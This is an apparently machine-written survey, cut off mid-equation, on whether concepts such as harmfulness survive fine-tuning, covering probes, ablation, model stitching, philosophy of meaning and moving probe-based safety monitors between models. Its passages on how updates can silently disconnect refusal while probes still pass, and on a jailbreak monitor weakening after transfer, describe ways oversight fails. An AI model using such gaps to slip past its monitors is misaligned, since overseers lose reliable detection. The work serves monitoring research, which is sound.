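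Ablating 16 of the features that ranked high on both lists flipped the answer on 13% of statements, and ablating 54 flipped 27%. Equal numbers of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and random features 1%. Ablating the probe-only features mostly changed the probe's score. Part of the gap between shared and probe-only features follows from the design, since the shared features were selected partly for their influence on the answer. The gap also narrowed, to 12.2% against 8.5%, when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the statements and ablated them on the other half. The more telling result is that a large probe weight was a poor guide to a feature's influence on the answer. One reason is that a feature contributes *f*ᵢ(*w*·*d*ᵢ) to the probe's score, so a large weight on a rarely active feature contributes almost nothing. Ablating features chosen by strength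 as well as weight flipped 17.6% of answers, nearly three times as many as ablating the features with the largest weights.

*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) explains how training a probe can produce this mismatch. When activations vary independently along several directions, ordinary regression gives each direction a weight equal to its covariance with the target divided by its own variance. In a finite sample, even a direction that the network ignores has a small covariance with the target by chance. Suppose a direction that the network uses has covariance 1 and variance 1, and an unused one has covariance 0.001 and variance 0.0001. Their weights are 1 and 10, so the probe points mostly along the unused direction. Ridge regression adds a constant to each variance before dividing. With a constant of 0.1, the weights become 0.91 and 0.01. *Pretty Linear Liars* suggests choosing the constant by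 how well interventions along the resulting direction work, instead of by accuracy on held-out data, as is common.

### Same inputs, different effects

Two features can respond to the same inputs and still have different causal roles. For example, both might fire on every harmful request, but one makes a refusal more likely and the other makes the reply mention a helpline. Probing could not tell them apart, because they predict the label equally well. If an update disconnected the refusal feature but left the helpline feature working, a tester who identified features by the inputs that trigger them could miss the change and report that the harmfulness feature had survived.

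Some recent methods therefore describe what activates a feature separately from what the feature affects. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) works from the weights. It compares the direction that activates a feature with the vectors for input tokens, and the direction the feature writes with the vectors for output tokens. This comparison misses features that have no direct link to input or output tokens and instead change which earlier words the model attends to, so the method also checks for those. *From Input to Output* (2026) has a language model write prompts that should activate a feature and closely related prompts that shouldn't. It separately scores whether a description predicts the effect of intervening on the feature. A third score rates whether the inputs and effects make sense together.

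Comparing a feature's effects across versions is harder when the right effect depends on the context. A feature that helps a model copy a word has to promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) found that such features need not push the output in any fixed direction, even though each does one job. If a tester averaged a feature's effects over prompts, the result might be close to zero. The tester has to compare the versions prompt by prompt, or check whether the feature still performs the same operation, such as promoting the word to be copied.

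Some pairs of features also seem to be duplicates. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026), two features for plural nouns had almost the same interactions with every later feature in the circuits under study, and the researchers regard many of their features as partly redundant. If an update removed one feature in such a pair and strengthened the other, the causal role would survive the loss.

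### Effects that other parts restore

Redundancy makes a weak ablation result hard to interpret. McGrath and colleagues give a minimal example, *y* = *x* + *f*(*x*, *u*), where *x* normally equals the input *u*. The backup *f* outputs 0 when *x* equals *u*, and outputs *u* otherwise. Setting *x* to 0 therefore leaves *y* unchanged, even though *x* normally supplies the whole output.

In a 7-billion-parameter language model of the Chinchilla family from Google DeepMind, later layers partly compensated when researchers removed an earlier one. On 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport a player is known for, the researchers replaced one layer's output at a time with its output on other prompts. They then measured how much each later layer contributed to the score of the word that the intact model preferred. When they removed an attention layer in this way, a later one often contributed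 more, and some later layers that normally lower the score lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two responses together made up for about 70% of the drop in the score. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) studied individual attention heads in the smaller Pythia-1B and likewise found that compensation was common in later layers but incomplete, so removing a head still had a small measurable effect.

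Measuring the direct effect avoids much of this problem. The direct effect is the change in output when the tester alters *z* and holds every other part at its value in the undisturbed run, so the backup cannot compensate. In the minimal example, setting *x* to 0 has a direct effect of −*u* and a total effect of 0. But the direct effect leaves out everything a state does through later layers, which is nearly all of an early layer's influence. Comparing two versions therefore requires both the direct and total effects. If an update weakens the backup, ablating a concept will do more damage even though the concept contributes as much as before. The same caution applies to the necessity check, since a direction can fail it because other parts compensated.

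### States that never occur naturally

Interventions can put a network into states it never reaches by itself. In the old version, the second coordinate runs from 0 to 1, so steering it to 10 shows how the later layers react to a value outside that range. That reaction may have little to do with the concept's normal role. Patching is safer, but it can still produce such states, because a value from one input may never occur with the rest of the activation from another.

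Researchers usually respond by taking replacement values from real inputs, keeping the changes small and checking that the model still works. McGrath and colleagues drew replacements from 15 other prompts. Tiwari and colleagues report that ablating their shared features removed only 5.7% of the activation's length on average, and that the model still answered "True" or "False" every time. The check on answers is weak because a damaged model could still produce one-word answers, but they also found only a modest shift in the model's next-token probabilities. These checks reduce the worry but don't remove it, and they have to be run on each version because an intervention that stays within the old version's normal range may fall outside the new one's.

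The objection has done most damage to model stitching, which tests a whole layer at once. The tester cuts network *f* after layer *i* and network *g* after layer *j*, and joins the front of *f* to the back of *g* with a map *T*:

*h*(*x*) = *g*₍>*j*₎(*T*(*f*₍≤*i*₎(*x*))).

The tester freezes both halves and fits only *T*, usually an affine map. The layers count as similar if the joined network does about as well as *g*. In the example, a *T* that multiplies the second coordinate by 3 lets the new version's later layers use the old activations correctly. If *T* leaves the activations unchanged, stitching is the same as patching a whole layer between versions.

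One common way to fit *T* is to train it until the joined network gives correct answers. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that this could join layers from very different depths with high accuracy. They suspected that *T* was producing new representations that happened to work, instead of matching the ones that the receiving layers normally get. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, checked whether the method rates each layer of a network as most similar to itself. It did for 63.75% of layers in one type of image classifier and 24.17% in another. Fitting *T* to bring the activations of *f* as close as possible to those of *g*, without regard to the answers, gave 100% for both. Balogh and Jelasity attribute the failures to activations that the receiving half never gets in normal use but that still produce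 the right answer.

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) give an even starker example in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*. They trained one network to classify plain patches of colour and joined it to the back half of another that recognised handwritten digits. The joined network classified the colours with 100% accuracy, although the patches contained no digits. The digit network alone scored 99.0% on digits. Even random vectors in ten clusters could be stitched in, because *T* only has to send the ten clusters to ten places that the receiving half can tell apart. Smith and colleagues point out that a successful stitch therefore can't show that two networks capture the same information.

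A state's causal role includes both the inputs that produce it and its later effects, but ordinary stitching tests only the effects. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, also take the inputs into account. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust it until the front network represents it almost exactly as it represents the image. If the other network relies on the same cues, it should also treat the noise and the image alike. They fit *T* on the adjusted noise to reproduce the other network's own responses to it, then test *T* on ordinary images. One front network had learned to classify pictures by the colour of a single planted pixel. Ordinary stitching rated it highly similar, in the deeper layers, to a network trained on normal pictures, but under the new method their agreement fell to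 chance. Athanasiadis and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and they concede that there is no independent standard of functional similarity for checking such results.

### Which uses count

Perhaps the most serious objection to the causal-role test is that almost nothing would pass it. Fine-tuning changes the weights that act on a concept, so it changes what the concept does, at least slightly. If a concept stays the same only when all its uses do, then every update replaces every concept. Philosophers know this conclusion from holism about meaning.

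In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) discuss interpretability claims in general, but their advice can be used to construct a reply. They ask researchers to state what quantity a claim is about, which interventions would measure it, and which explanations the evidence can't tell apart. Evidence that ablating a direction changes refusals supports a claim about that intervention under the conditions tested, but doesn't establish that the direction is *the* mechanism of refusal. For the company with the chat model, the quantity might be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and the interventions might be ablating the harmfulness direction on harmful requests and patching it into harmless ones. The concept keeps its role if both indirect effects stay within, say, five percentage points of their old values. A change in how politely the model refuses would not count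 as a change in the concept's role.

This makes sameness relative to a purpose, and a developer could draw up a list that the new version is sure to pass. Writing the list and the tolerances before the update reduces that risk. The geometric test has a similar problem, since its result depends on which transformations the tester permits. Williams and colleagues defend this kind of relativity in general, arguing that a network need not have one true decomposition into parts and that a good decomposition is one that helps with the task at hand, such as controlling outputs or detecting deception.

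Purpose doesn't settle every case, however. If an updated model still recognises harmful requests but no longer refuses them, only half of the concept's role survives, and there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether the model still has the same concept. Williams and colleagues report a similar view about beliefs in language models from the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Ben Levinstein, who hold that a representation can meet the requirements for belief to varying degrees. On that approach, a tester would report which of the listed uses survived and how strongly, and would call the concept "the same" only if nearly all of them did.

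## The earlier dispute over sameness of meaning between networks

In the 1990s, philosophers argued about whether two networks can share a concept or only have similar ones. They were more interested in human minds than in software, and they used tiny networks as test cases. Some had only three hidden units, which compute the values between a network's input and its output. But one side proposed a geometric test, and several of the objections to it also apply to comparing a model with its fine-tuned successor.

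### Positions and axes

The philosopher Paul Churchland made the geometric proposal in a 1986 paper. Laakso and Cottrell (2012) write in *Churchland on Connectionism* that this paper established him as the main advocate of neural networks in philosophy. Churchland held that a brain or network represents things by positions in an activation space. On this view, called state space semantics, a concept's meaning is its position along the relevant axes, and two concepts are similar in meaning if their positions are close.

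Churchland used a space of faces as an illustration. Each axis measures a property such as nose width, so faces that look alike lie close together. The philosophers Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, point out that closeness tracks resemblance only with the right axes. If the nose axis measured the person's weight instead, distances would no longer predict which faces look alike.

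Their main argument against Churchland dates from a 1992 book and has five steps:

1. Two concepts are similar if they have similar positions in the same space.
2. To compare one person's concept with another's, we therefore have to know that their spaces are the same.
3. Two spaces are the same only if their axes are the same.
4. The axes have to match in meaning, because the theory locates concepts by meaningful properties such as nose width.
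5. But whether two axes mean the same is itself a question about sameness of meaning, which is the problem the theory was supposed to solve.

In the first section's example, anyone who assumed that the rotated network's first axis still represented harmfulness would have misread every activation.

### Distances instead of axes

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, reject the third step. They agree that a representation's meaning depends on its relations to other representations, but they argue that we can compare those relations without matching any axes. On their account, two points represent the same thing if each has the same distances to the other points in its own space. To compare two networks this way, they give both the same *m* inputs, measure the distance between every pair of activations in each network, and correlate the two lists of *m*(*m* − 1)/2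 distances.

Calvo Garzón (1999), in *A Connectionist Defence of the Inscrutability Thesis*, reproduces a small example from earlier work. One network has a single hidden unit and represents three things as 0, 50 and 100. Another has two hidden units and represents the same things as (0, 0), (30, 30) and (80, 0). The distances between these points are 50, 100 and 50 in the first network and about 42, 80 and 58 in the second, and the two sets of distances have a correlation of 0.91. This measure can compare networks with different numbers of axes, without any need to interpret the axes. It is an early form of representational similarity analysis (RSA), and because it uses straight-line distances, rotation never changes the score.

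Laakso and Cottrell tested it on networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. To imitate species with different senses, they encoded each sample in four ways. Three encodings (real, binary and Gaussian) were based on measurements of the light each sample reflected. The fourth, called sequential, gave the network only the digits of the sample's number in a list ordered by colour. In a second experiment they varied the number of hidden units from 1 to 10, and the networks with 1 or 2 didn't learn the task.

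| Networks compared | Correlation of hidden-layer distances |
|---|---|
| Same encoding, three hidden units, different random starts | Above 0.87 |
| Real, binary and Gaussian encodings, three hidden units | Above 0.8 |
| Same encoding, 3 to 10 hidden units | 0.934 on average |
| Real and sequential encodings, second experiment | About 0.3 |

The agreement between networks of different sizes is impressive because their hidden layers had little in common with the inputs (the average correlations were 0.23 and 0.33). The agreement between "species" is weaker evidence than it looks, because the real and Gaussian inputs had a correlation of nearly 1 before any training, and the binary inputs had a correlation of about 0.6 with both. Only the sequential encoding was very different from the others, and most of the agreement with it disappeared in the second experiment. Laakso and Cottrell think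 shorter training was the likely cause, but they didn't test this. In a follow-up published in 2000, they compared the rank order of the distances and found high agreement between all networks with at least three hidden units.

Churchland accepted the new measure and changed his theory. In 1998 he wrote that two networks have the same conceptual organisation if some combination of rotation, shift and mirror reflection makes their representations coincide. This is the rotation test with shifts also allowed. But he also required the representations to have causal relations to stable features of the environment. The leading defender of geometry had therefore adopted the half of the causal-role test that concerns which inputs produce a state.

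### What distances leave out

Fodor and Lepore replied in 1999 that the new measure can show that creatures with different numbers of neurons are in similar brain states, but not that those states have similar meanings. An axis of a neural space is a neuron's activity, whereas an axis of a semantic space is a property such as hardness.

They illustrate the gap with two people's concepts of a rock. One person classifies things only as hard or soft, black or white, and heavy or light. The other adds two more axes, how alive and how abstract a thing is, and believes that rocks are more alive than turtles and as abstract as numbers. The two agree about rocks on the three shared axes, yet it would be odd to say that they have the same concept. This isn't a convincing objection to comparing distances, because the second person's extra beliefs change how far rocks are from turtles and numbers. The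 distances would therefore differ between the two people, as long as the test inputs included turtles and numbers.

Their other example is much harder to answer. A certain activation state of a small group of neurons might have the function of making an animal flee. If the same neurons, with the same connections to each other, were part of a larger brain, that state could still occur but might no longer cause flight, because its effect also depends on the neurons' other connections. The function could disappear even if all the distances within the group stayed the same. More recently, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues have argued that incorrect inferences about mechanism could explain contradictory findings from RSA studies that compare vision networks with primate brains.

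Fodor and Lepore also raised the problem of collateral information, their term for facts that a person knows about something but that don't seem to be part of the concept. One person may believe that Nebraska is a thousand miles from Guadalajara, while another has never heard of Guadalajara. If every such belief affects the position of "Nebraska" in a person's state space, the two people have different concepts of Nebraska, and Churchland's theory has no rule for deciding which differences to ignore.

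Calvo Garzón argues that Laakso and Cottrell's experiments don't address this problem, because all their networks learned from the same colour samples. Real people have different histories, yet a dog breeder and someone who has met only a few dogs may be equally good at recognising dogs. As a simple example, Calvo Garzón imagines networks that learn to add two numbers, each between 0 and 0.5 in steps of 0.1. One network learns from five pairs spread evenly over the range. Another learns from 14 pairs, most with sums between 0.2 and 0.4. Calvo Garzón assumes both learn to add correctly, but expects their hidden-layer distances to correlate poorly.

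In *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge*, Calvo Garzón (2003) concludes that the distance measure cannot answer the objection. This conclusion is based on a prediction, since the thesis reports no experiment with such networks. Cottrell told Calvo Garzón that the original experiments were never meant to address the problem.

### Clusters as the carriers of content

If two networks do the same job but the distances between their activations correlate poorly, either their concepts differ or the distance test is too strict. Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, takes the second view. He argues that content belongs to clusters of activations rather than to single units or exact positions. Training tends to bring together the activations of inputs that the network should treat alike. NETtalk, a 1980s network that converted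 written English into speech sounds, separated vowels from consonants in its hidden layer, although its training targets were individual sounds.

On Shea's account, a cluster represents a task-relevant property that its inputs share and that inputs in other clusters lack. Networks with different numbers of units can therefore have clusters with the same content. Distances between activations help determine which ones form a cluster, but the arrangement of the clusters isn't part of what they represent. If an update moved the clusters for harmful and medical requests further apart but left the same requests in each, Laakso and Cottrell's correlation might fall while the content stayed the same.

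Shea therefore treats a high correlation as sufficient for sameness of content but not necessary, and it is sufficient only if both networks give the same outputs for the same inputs. An updated model that recognises harmful requests but no longer refuses them doesn't meet this condition, so matching distances don't establish that the content is the same, even on the theory most favourable to using them as evidence.

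Shea also suggests measuring distances by how much they affect the next layer. Distances measured this way do not change in the stretched network whose readout compensates for the stretch. This brings the geometric test much closer to the causal-role test. Shea says the suggestion needs empirical testing. The theory as a whole is also hard to apply where activations don't form distinct clusters.

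### If role fixes meaning

Conceptual role semantics, a theory associated with the philosopher Ned Block, holds that a concept's meaning is its role within the system that contains it (summarised in Goldstone and Rogosky, 2002, *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*). For instance, a belief counts as the belief that dogs bark because of its causal role in a person's thinking. The causal-role test applies the same idea to networks.

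The difficulty is holism, which is also a problem for the causal-role test. Any two people differ in some of their beliefs, so their concepts play different roles. If a concept's whole role fixes its meaning, no two people share a concept. Goldstone and Rogosky point out that the result is even worse for the same person over time, because someone who learned that mushrooms grow from spores would lose the concept of a mushroom. Updating a model raises much the same problem.

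Many philosophers, including Block by Fodor and Lepore's count, reply that concepts only have to be similar, not identical. Fodor answers with a dilemma. Suppose two people have similar concepts of George Washington because they share most of their beliefs about him. If they hold literally the same beliefs, then some contents are identical. If their beliefs are only similar, then the explanation assumes the notion of similarity it was meant to explain.

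Fodor and Lepore add that similarity can't substitute for identity. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but the person is still alive. Things are always similar in some respect, and a small difference in another respect may be the one that matters, as when two landscapes can look very much alike but only one has a tiger in it.

The dilemma is less of a threat to measures that don't count shared beliefs. Laakso and Cottrell's measure requires only shared inputs, and an intervention study requires only shared inputs and a common way to measure outputs. It still matters in which respects the networks are similar, because a correlation of 0.93 doesn't show whether the remaining difference is trivial or affects exactly the requests a monitor has to catch.

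Another reply is that only a core of uses fixes a concept's meaning. The core of "bachelor" would include being unmarried but not being untidy. This reply requires a principled division between truths of meaning and truths of fact, which the philosopher W. V. Quine had attacked and which both Churchland and his critics reject. A developer who lists a concept's uses before the update needs no such division, because the list stipulates a core. The developer can then check whether those uses survived, but can't use the list to determine what the concept means in general.

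### Matching concepts by their relations

Goldstone and Rogosky respond to holism by replacing identity with correspondence. Two concepts correspond if they play equivalent roles in their systems, even if their contents differ somewhat. Correspondence is stricter than similarity. One person's concept of an alligator may be similar to another's concept of a crocodile, but the two don't correspond, because the first person's concept of a crocodile is a better match for the second person's.

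They wrote an algorithm called ABSURDIST to show that internal relations can be enough to find these matches. The basic version takes only the distances between concepts within each system as input. Suppose that in an old version of a model, harmfulness is 7 from medical content and 9 from legal content, and those two are 4 apart. The new version has three unlabelled concepts, where *x* is 7.2 from *y* and 8.9 from *z*, and *y* is 4.1 from *z*. The algorithm gives each possible pairing of an old concept with a new one a score between 0 and 1, starting near 0.5.

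To find the support for pairing harmfulness with *x*, it compares each distance from harmfulness with each distance from *x*. A gap of *d* between two distances counts as *e*⁻ᵈ, so close matches count most. The algorithm multiplies each result by the current score of the other pairing involved, adds them up, and divides by the number of other concepts:

(0.82 + 0.15 + 0.17 + 0.90) × 0.5 / 2 = 0.51.

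The same calculation gives 0.26 for *y* and 0.28 for *z*, so *x* starts ahead. Over many rounds, competing pairings weaken each other and compatible ones strengthen each other, until most scores approach 0 or 1.

Goldstone and Rogosky tested the algorithm on random points and a slightly distorted copy of them. With 0.3% noise, it matched every concept correctly in fewer than half of the runs with three-concept systems, but in 92% of the runs with 15-concept systems. Matching 15 concepts at random would succeed less than once in a trillion attempts. The algorithm did better on larger systems because each concept had more relations to identify it by.

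However, the method is fragile. With 0.6% noise, it matched all 15 concepts in only 17% of runs. Real networks can differ by far more than this amount of noise. Bakker and Louizos, using a different procedure, matched only about a fifth of their anchors between unrelated language models.

Outside information greatly improved the matching. Favoring one correct pairing at the start helped match the other concepts too. Combining internal distances with the concepts' absolute coordinates worked better than either alone, even with the total weight held constant. Absolute coordinates are useful only when the two systems' axes correspond, as they do at the start of fine-tuning. A slightly distorted copy is also more like an updated model than like a second person. But even a perfect match would show only which new concept is the counterpart of the old one, not whether it still causes a refusal.

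### Versions with a common ancestor

The argument about axes is weaker when one network is a quantized or fine-tuned version of the other, because each coordinate in the old version has an obvious counterpart in the new one. This correspondence identifies which axes to compare but doesn't establish that they still mean the same thing. Fodor and Lepore similarly distinguish identifying neurons by their anatomy from identifying them by their function. Whether the meaning has changed is then an empirical question about what the update did to each axis or direction. A successor trained from scratch has no such correspondence with the old network, so the argument applies in full unless the tester uses relations or shared inputs instead.

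Different histories are also less of a problem here, because a fine-tuned model shares its whole history with the old version up to the update, and the developer usually knows what data came afterwards. Calvo Garzón's prediction is about networks with separate histories, so it gives little reason to expect a low correlation between the two versions. They can still differ in collateral information. A model fine-tuned on medical records, for example, learns many new facts about drugs, and its representation of drugs may move relative to its other representations even though most people would say it has the same concept.

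Ancestry does not help with the flight example. An update can preserve a state exactly and still change how later layers use it, as in the network whose weight from harmfulness to refusal became zero. Ancestry also does not remove the problem of holism.

Accepting similarity in place of identity creates a further difficulty over a series of updates, because similarity, unlike identity, need not carry over from one step to the next. Suppose a developer allows the effect of the harmfulness direction on refusals to change by up to five percentage points per update, and each of four updates reduces it by four points. Every version passes when compared with the one before, but the last differs from the original by 16 points. The developer can catch this drift by also comparing each new version with the original, which requires keeping the original model or a full record of its test results.

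## How far function and geometry constrain each other

Two versions of a model can give the same outputs on every input and still arrange their activations differently. How much room they have depends on the network and on the layer. Braun and colleagues worked out the answer for a network simple enough to analyse exactly, the two-layer linear network

*y* = *W*₂*W*₁*x*.

The matrix *W*₁ turns an input *x* into a hidden activation *h* = *W*₁*x*, and the readout *W*₂ turns *h* into the output. Braun and colleagues describe the geometry with a similarity matrix, which holds the dot product between the hidden activations of every pair of inputs.

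### One function, many geometries

For any invertible matrix *Q*, replacing *W*₁ with *QW*₁ and *W*₂ with *W*₂*Q*⁻¹ leaves every output the same, because *Q*⁻¹ and *Q* cancel in the product. The activations change from *h* to *Qh*, so the dot product of two activations *h* and *g* changes from *h*ᵀ*g* to *h*ᵀ*Q*ᵀ*Qg*. If the activations fill the hidden space, the similarity matrix stays the same only when *Q*ᵀ*Q* = *I*, so *Q* must be a rotation or reflection.

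Suppose *W*₁ and *W*₂ are both the identity matrix in the imaginary network with one number for harmfulness and one for medical content. A harmful request (1, 0) then gives the output (1, 0), a refusal, and a medical request (0, 1) gives (0, 1), a recommendation to see a doctor. If *Q* has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), its inverse has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). The harmful request's activation becomes (2, 1) and the medical one's becomes (1, 1). The new readout turns (2, 1) into (2 − 1, −2 + 2) = (1, 0) and (1, 1) into (0, 1), so the outputs are the same as before, but the angle between the two activations has shrunk from 90 degrees to about 18.

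Changing the function without changing the geometry is just as easy. If we keep *W*₁ and swap the two rows of *W*₂, the network refuses medical questions and sends people with harmful requests to a doctor. Its hidden activations stay the same, so no measure that compares only those activations can detect the change.

Networks usually have more hidden units than their task needs. Braun and colleagues show that the hidden activations can then take almost any arrangement. In one demonstration, they chose weights for a network that reports where items belong in a hierarchy so that the items' activations form the shape of an elephant.

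They also simulated a random walk through sets of weights that all compute the same function. A linear decoder fitted to the starting activations and then left unchanged, like a frozen probe, quickly lost accuracy. A probe can therefore fail even when the network's function stays the same, but the simulation gives little evidence of how fast a real probe would degrade, because fine-tuning doesn't move weights at random.

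### What fixes the geometry

Trained networks often have orderly representations, so something besides the training task may be constraining them. Braun and colleagues examined generalisation, and robustness to noisy inputs and to noisy weights.

Generalisation can't be the explanation in these networks, because performance on new data depends only on the product *W*₂*W*₁, from which *Q* cancels. The effect of input noise also depends only on this product. Adding noise *ξ* with variance *σ*² to each entry of the input changes the output by *W*₂*W*₁*ξ*, which has an expected squared length of *σ*²‖*W*₂*W*₁‖².

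Noise in the weights is different. The hidden activations multiply any error in *W*₂, and *W*₂ multiplies any error in *W*₁. With suitably scaled noise, the expected loss therefore grows with

‖*W*₁*X*‖² + ‖*W*₂‖²,

where the columns of *X* are the inputs. Here *Q* no longer cancels. In the example, *X* is the identity matrix and the sum is ‖*Q*‖² + ‖*Q*⁻¹‖². If *Q* stretches space by factors *s*₁ and *s*₂ along two perpendicular directions, the sum equals *s*₁² + 1/*s*₁² + *s*₂² + 1/*s*₂². Its smallest possible value is 4, which it reaches only when both factors are 1 and *Q* is a rotation or reflection.

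| Network | Activations of the harmful and medical requests | Angle | Outputs | Sensitivity to weight noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 90° | Correct | 4 |
| Rotated by 90° | (0, 1) and (−1, 0) | 90° | Correct | 4 |
| Mixed by *Q* | (2, 1) and (1, 1) | 18° | Correct | 14 |
| Readout rows swapped | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 90° | Swapped | 4 |

Braun and colleagues prove more generally that the networks most robust to weight noise all have the same similarity matrix, which the training data determine. A real network need not be one of them. Training that penalises large weights pushes networks in this direction, and gradient descent may do so by itself, but they call this a bias of the training method, not a general principle. Minimising the size of both weight matrices, instead of the activations and the readout, also gives a unique geometry, but the two geometries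 generally differ unless the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

### Nonlinear networks

The same freedom exists in networks with ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Braun and colleagues trained such a network, with 1,024 hidden units, to recognise handwritten digits. They then adjusted its weights until the activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, while requiring that every training image keep its predicted label.

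Keeping the labels is a weaker condition than keeping the outputs, so they also made changes that preserve the outputs exactly, such as doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones, splitting a unit into two copies that each have half the outgoing weights, or adding a unit whose outgoing weights are zero. These changes can drastically alter the similarity matrix. The error on new images stayed the same, but it rose faster than before when noise was added to the weights. For instance, a unit with zero outgoing weights starts to affect the output as soon as noise changes those weights.

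Parameter symmetries are changes to a network's weights that leave its output unchanged. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) shows that in networks with one hidden layer, a broad class of these changes affects the activations only by adding, duplicating or rescaling features. A feature here is the list *v* of one unit's activations on the test inputs, and the similarity matrix is the sum of *vv*ᵀ over all units. Two identical added units with outgoing weights of 1 and −1 cancel in the output but add 2*vv*ᵀ to the similarity matrix. Multiplying their incoming weights by 10 and dividing their outgoing weights by 10 raises this to 200*vv*ᵀ, so units with no effect on the output can dominate the geometry.

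Theiss and colleagues then asked how similar such a network can look to a fixed reference, such as brain recordings, without changing its function. For ReLU networks, the range of possible correlations widens as units are added, up to a limit that is the same for every function. If no test input is a weighted average of the others (with negative weights allowed), correlations can get arbitrarily close to 1 or −1. With ten such inputs, 44 units beyond the minimum are enough.

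Training doesn't necessarily produce all the geometric variation that a function permits. In experiments on synthetic data, *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) found that wider networks learned more similar representations, even though extra width permits more variation. Under certain conditions, Theiss and colleagues also recover a unique geometry by selecting the network with the smallest weights from those related by symmetries. The idle features then disappear, and each remaining feature's weight in the similarity matrix matches its contribution to the function. Theiss and colleagues don't claim that their list of symmetries is complete.

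### Identical outputs and the final layer

The final layer of a language model has much less freedom. The model multiplies its last activation *h* by an output matrix Λ to get one score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and converts the logits into probabilities. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove that if two models give identical logits on every input under comparison, their final activations satisfy

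*h*′ = *A*⁻ᵀ*h* and Λ′ = Λ*A*ᵀ

for exactly one invertible matrix *A*. If the readout also adds a constant to each logit, the activations may differ by a fixed vector as well, which makes the relation affine.

The theorem assumes that both models' final activations have the same number of entries, *d*. It also assumes that the activations span all *d* dimensions, which requires comparing the models on at least *d* inputs, and that both output matrices have rank *d*, so moving an activation in any direction changes at least one logit.

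The proof uses *d* tokens whose rows in Λ are linearly independent. Their logits give *d* equations that determine the *d* entries of *h*. The same tokens' logits determine *h*′ in the other model. Since the logits are equal, a single matrix converts every *h* into the corresponding *h*′. Nielsen and colleagues credit earlier work with a similar theorem. They also point out that GPT-2's output matrix can easily meet the rank condition, because the model's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens is far larger than its number of dimensions.

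This condition also explains why the theorem doesn't rule out the elephants. The digit network has ten outputs and 1,024 hidden units, so the hidden activations can vary freely along at least 1,014 dimensions without changing the outputs.

Identical outputs therefore guarantee that the final layers pass the affine test, but not the rotation test, because *A* can distort angles as much as *Q* did. As with any invertible linear map, an old probe *w* has a counterpart on the new version, here *Aw*, that gives the same scores, but the frozen probe *w* may give different ones.

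Lee and Kondor argue that a family of probes should always include these counterparts, because otherwise a property could seem readable in one version but not the other, although both contain the same information. They prove that the only such families with a finite number of adjustable coefficients are polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes have degree 1. Degree 2 helps when a property depends on a combination of two others. For example, to detect replies that either comply with a harmful request or refuse a harmless one, they combined a score for the prompt's risk with a score for refusal. The AUC was 0.906 with a linear combination and 0.976 with a degree-2 combination.

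### The part of the space that probes detect

A monitor built from probes doesn't need two models to match in every dimension. If the weights of *k* probes form the rows of a matrix *P*, any direction *v* with *Pv* = 0 has no effect on their scores. Lee and Kondor treat activations that differ only along such directions as the same point, and call the resulting space the probe-visible quotient. With 11 probes on a model with 3,584-dimensional activations, the quotient has at most 11 dimensions. Lee and Kondor prove that if the probes on two models can express the same set of scores, an invertible linear map connects the two quotients, even when the models differ in size.

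They used this idea to move monitors from Qwen-2.5-7B to other models, including Mistral-7B, from a different developer. They trained 11 probes on labelled examples in Qwen and found the directions the probes respond to. Then they ran both models on the same unlabelled texts and fitted a linear map between the two quotients. They used the labels for Mistral only to measure the results.

| Concept | AUC on Qwen-7B | Moved to Qwen-3B | Moved to Mistral-7B | Moved to a model with random weights |
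|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.926 | 0.580 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.669 | 0.522 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.772 | 0.773 | 0.632 |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.966 | 0.972 | 0.511 |
| Moderation categories | 0.890 | 0.836 | 0.820 | 0.512 |

Most of the monitors weakened only slightly, but the jailbreak monitor became much weaker on Mistral. A further test used the moved probes to choose among eight sampled replies to each prompt. On Mistral, this reduced the share of harmful prompts that received a substantive answer from 73.8% to 58.4%, while the model refused 5% of harmless prompts.

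These results are evidence, separate from the theorem about identical outputs, that a linear map can connect two models' representations of these concepts. The theorem doesn't imply the results because Qwen and Mistral give different outputs, and Lee and Kondor took the activations from three-quarters of the way through each model instead of the final layer.

Lee and Kondor consider it an advantage that a map between quotients should fail for concepts the probes don't cover. They left privacy violations out of a set of probes and then moved a probe for this concept to Mistral. Its AUC was 0.677 through the quotient and 0.929 through a map fitted to the full activations. They worry that the full map gives no warning when it carries over a concept that nobody checked. But the warning comes from the share of the probe's squared length that lies within the quotient, which was only 1.4% for privacy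 violations. A developer can calculate this share on the old model and still use the full map, which produced the better monitor.

### Two meanings of functional similarity

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, derive the result that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity, but not the reverse. This seems to contradict Braun and colleagues. The network with the swapped readout looks like a counterexample because it has the same activations as the original but different outputs.

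The conflict comes from the definitions. Almudévar and Ortega call two representations *Z*₁ and *Z*₂ functionally similar for a task *Y* if

*I*(*Z*₂; *Y* | *Z*₁) = *I*(*Z*₁; *Y* | *Z*₂) = 0,

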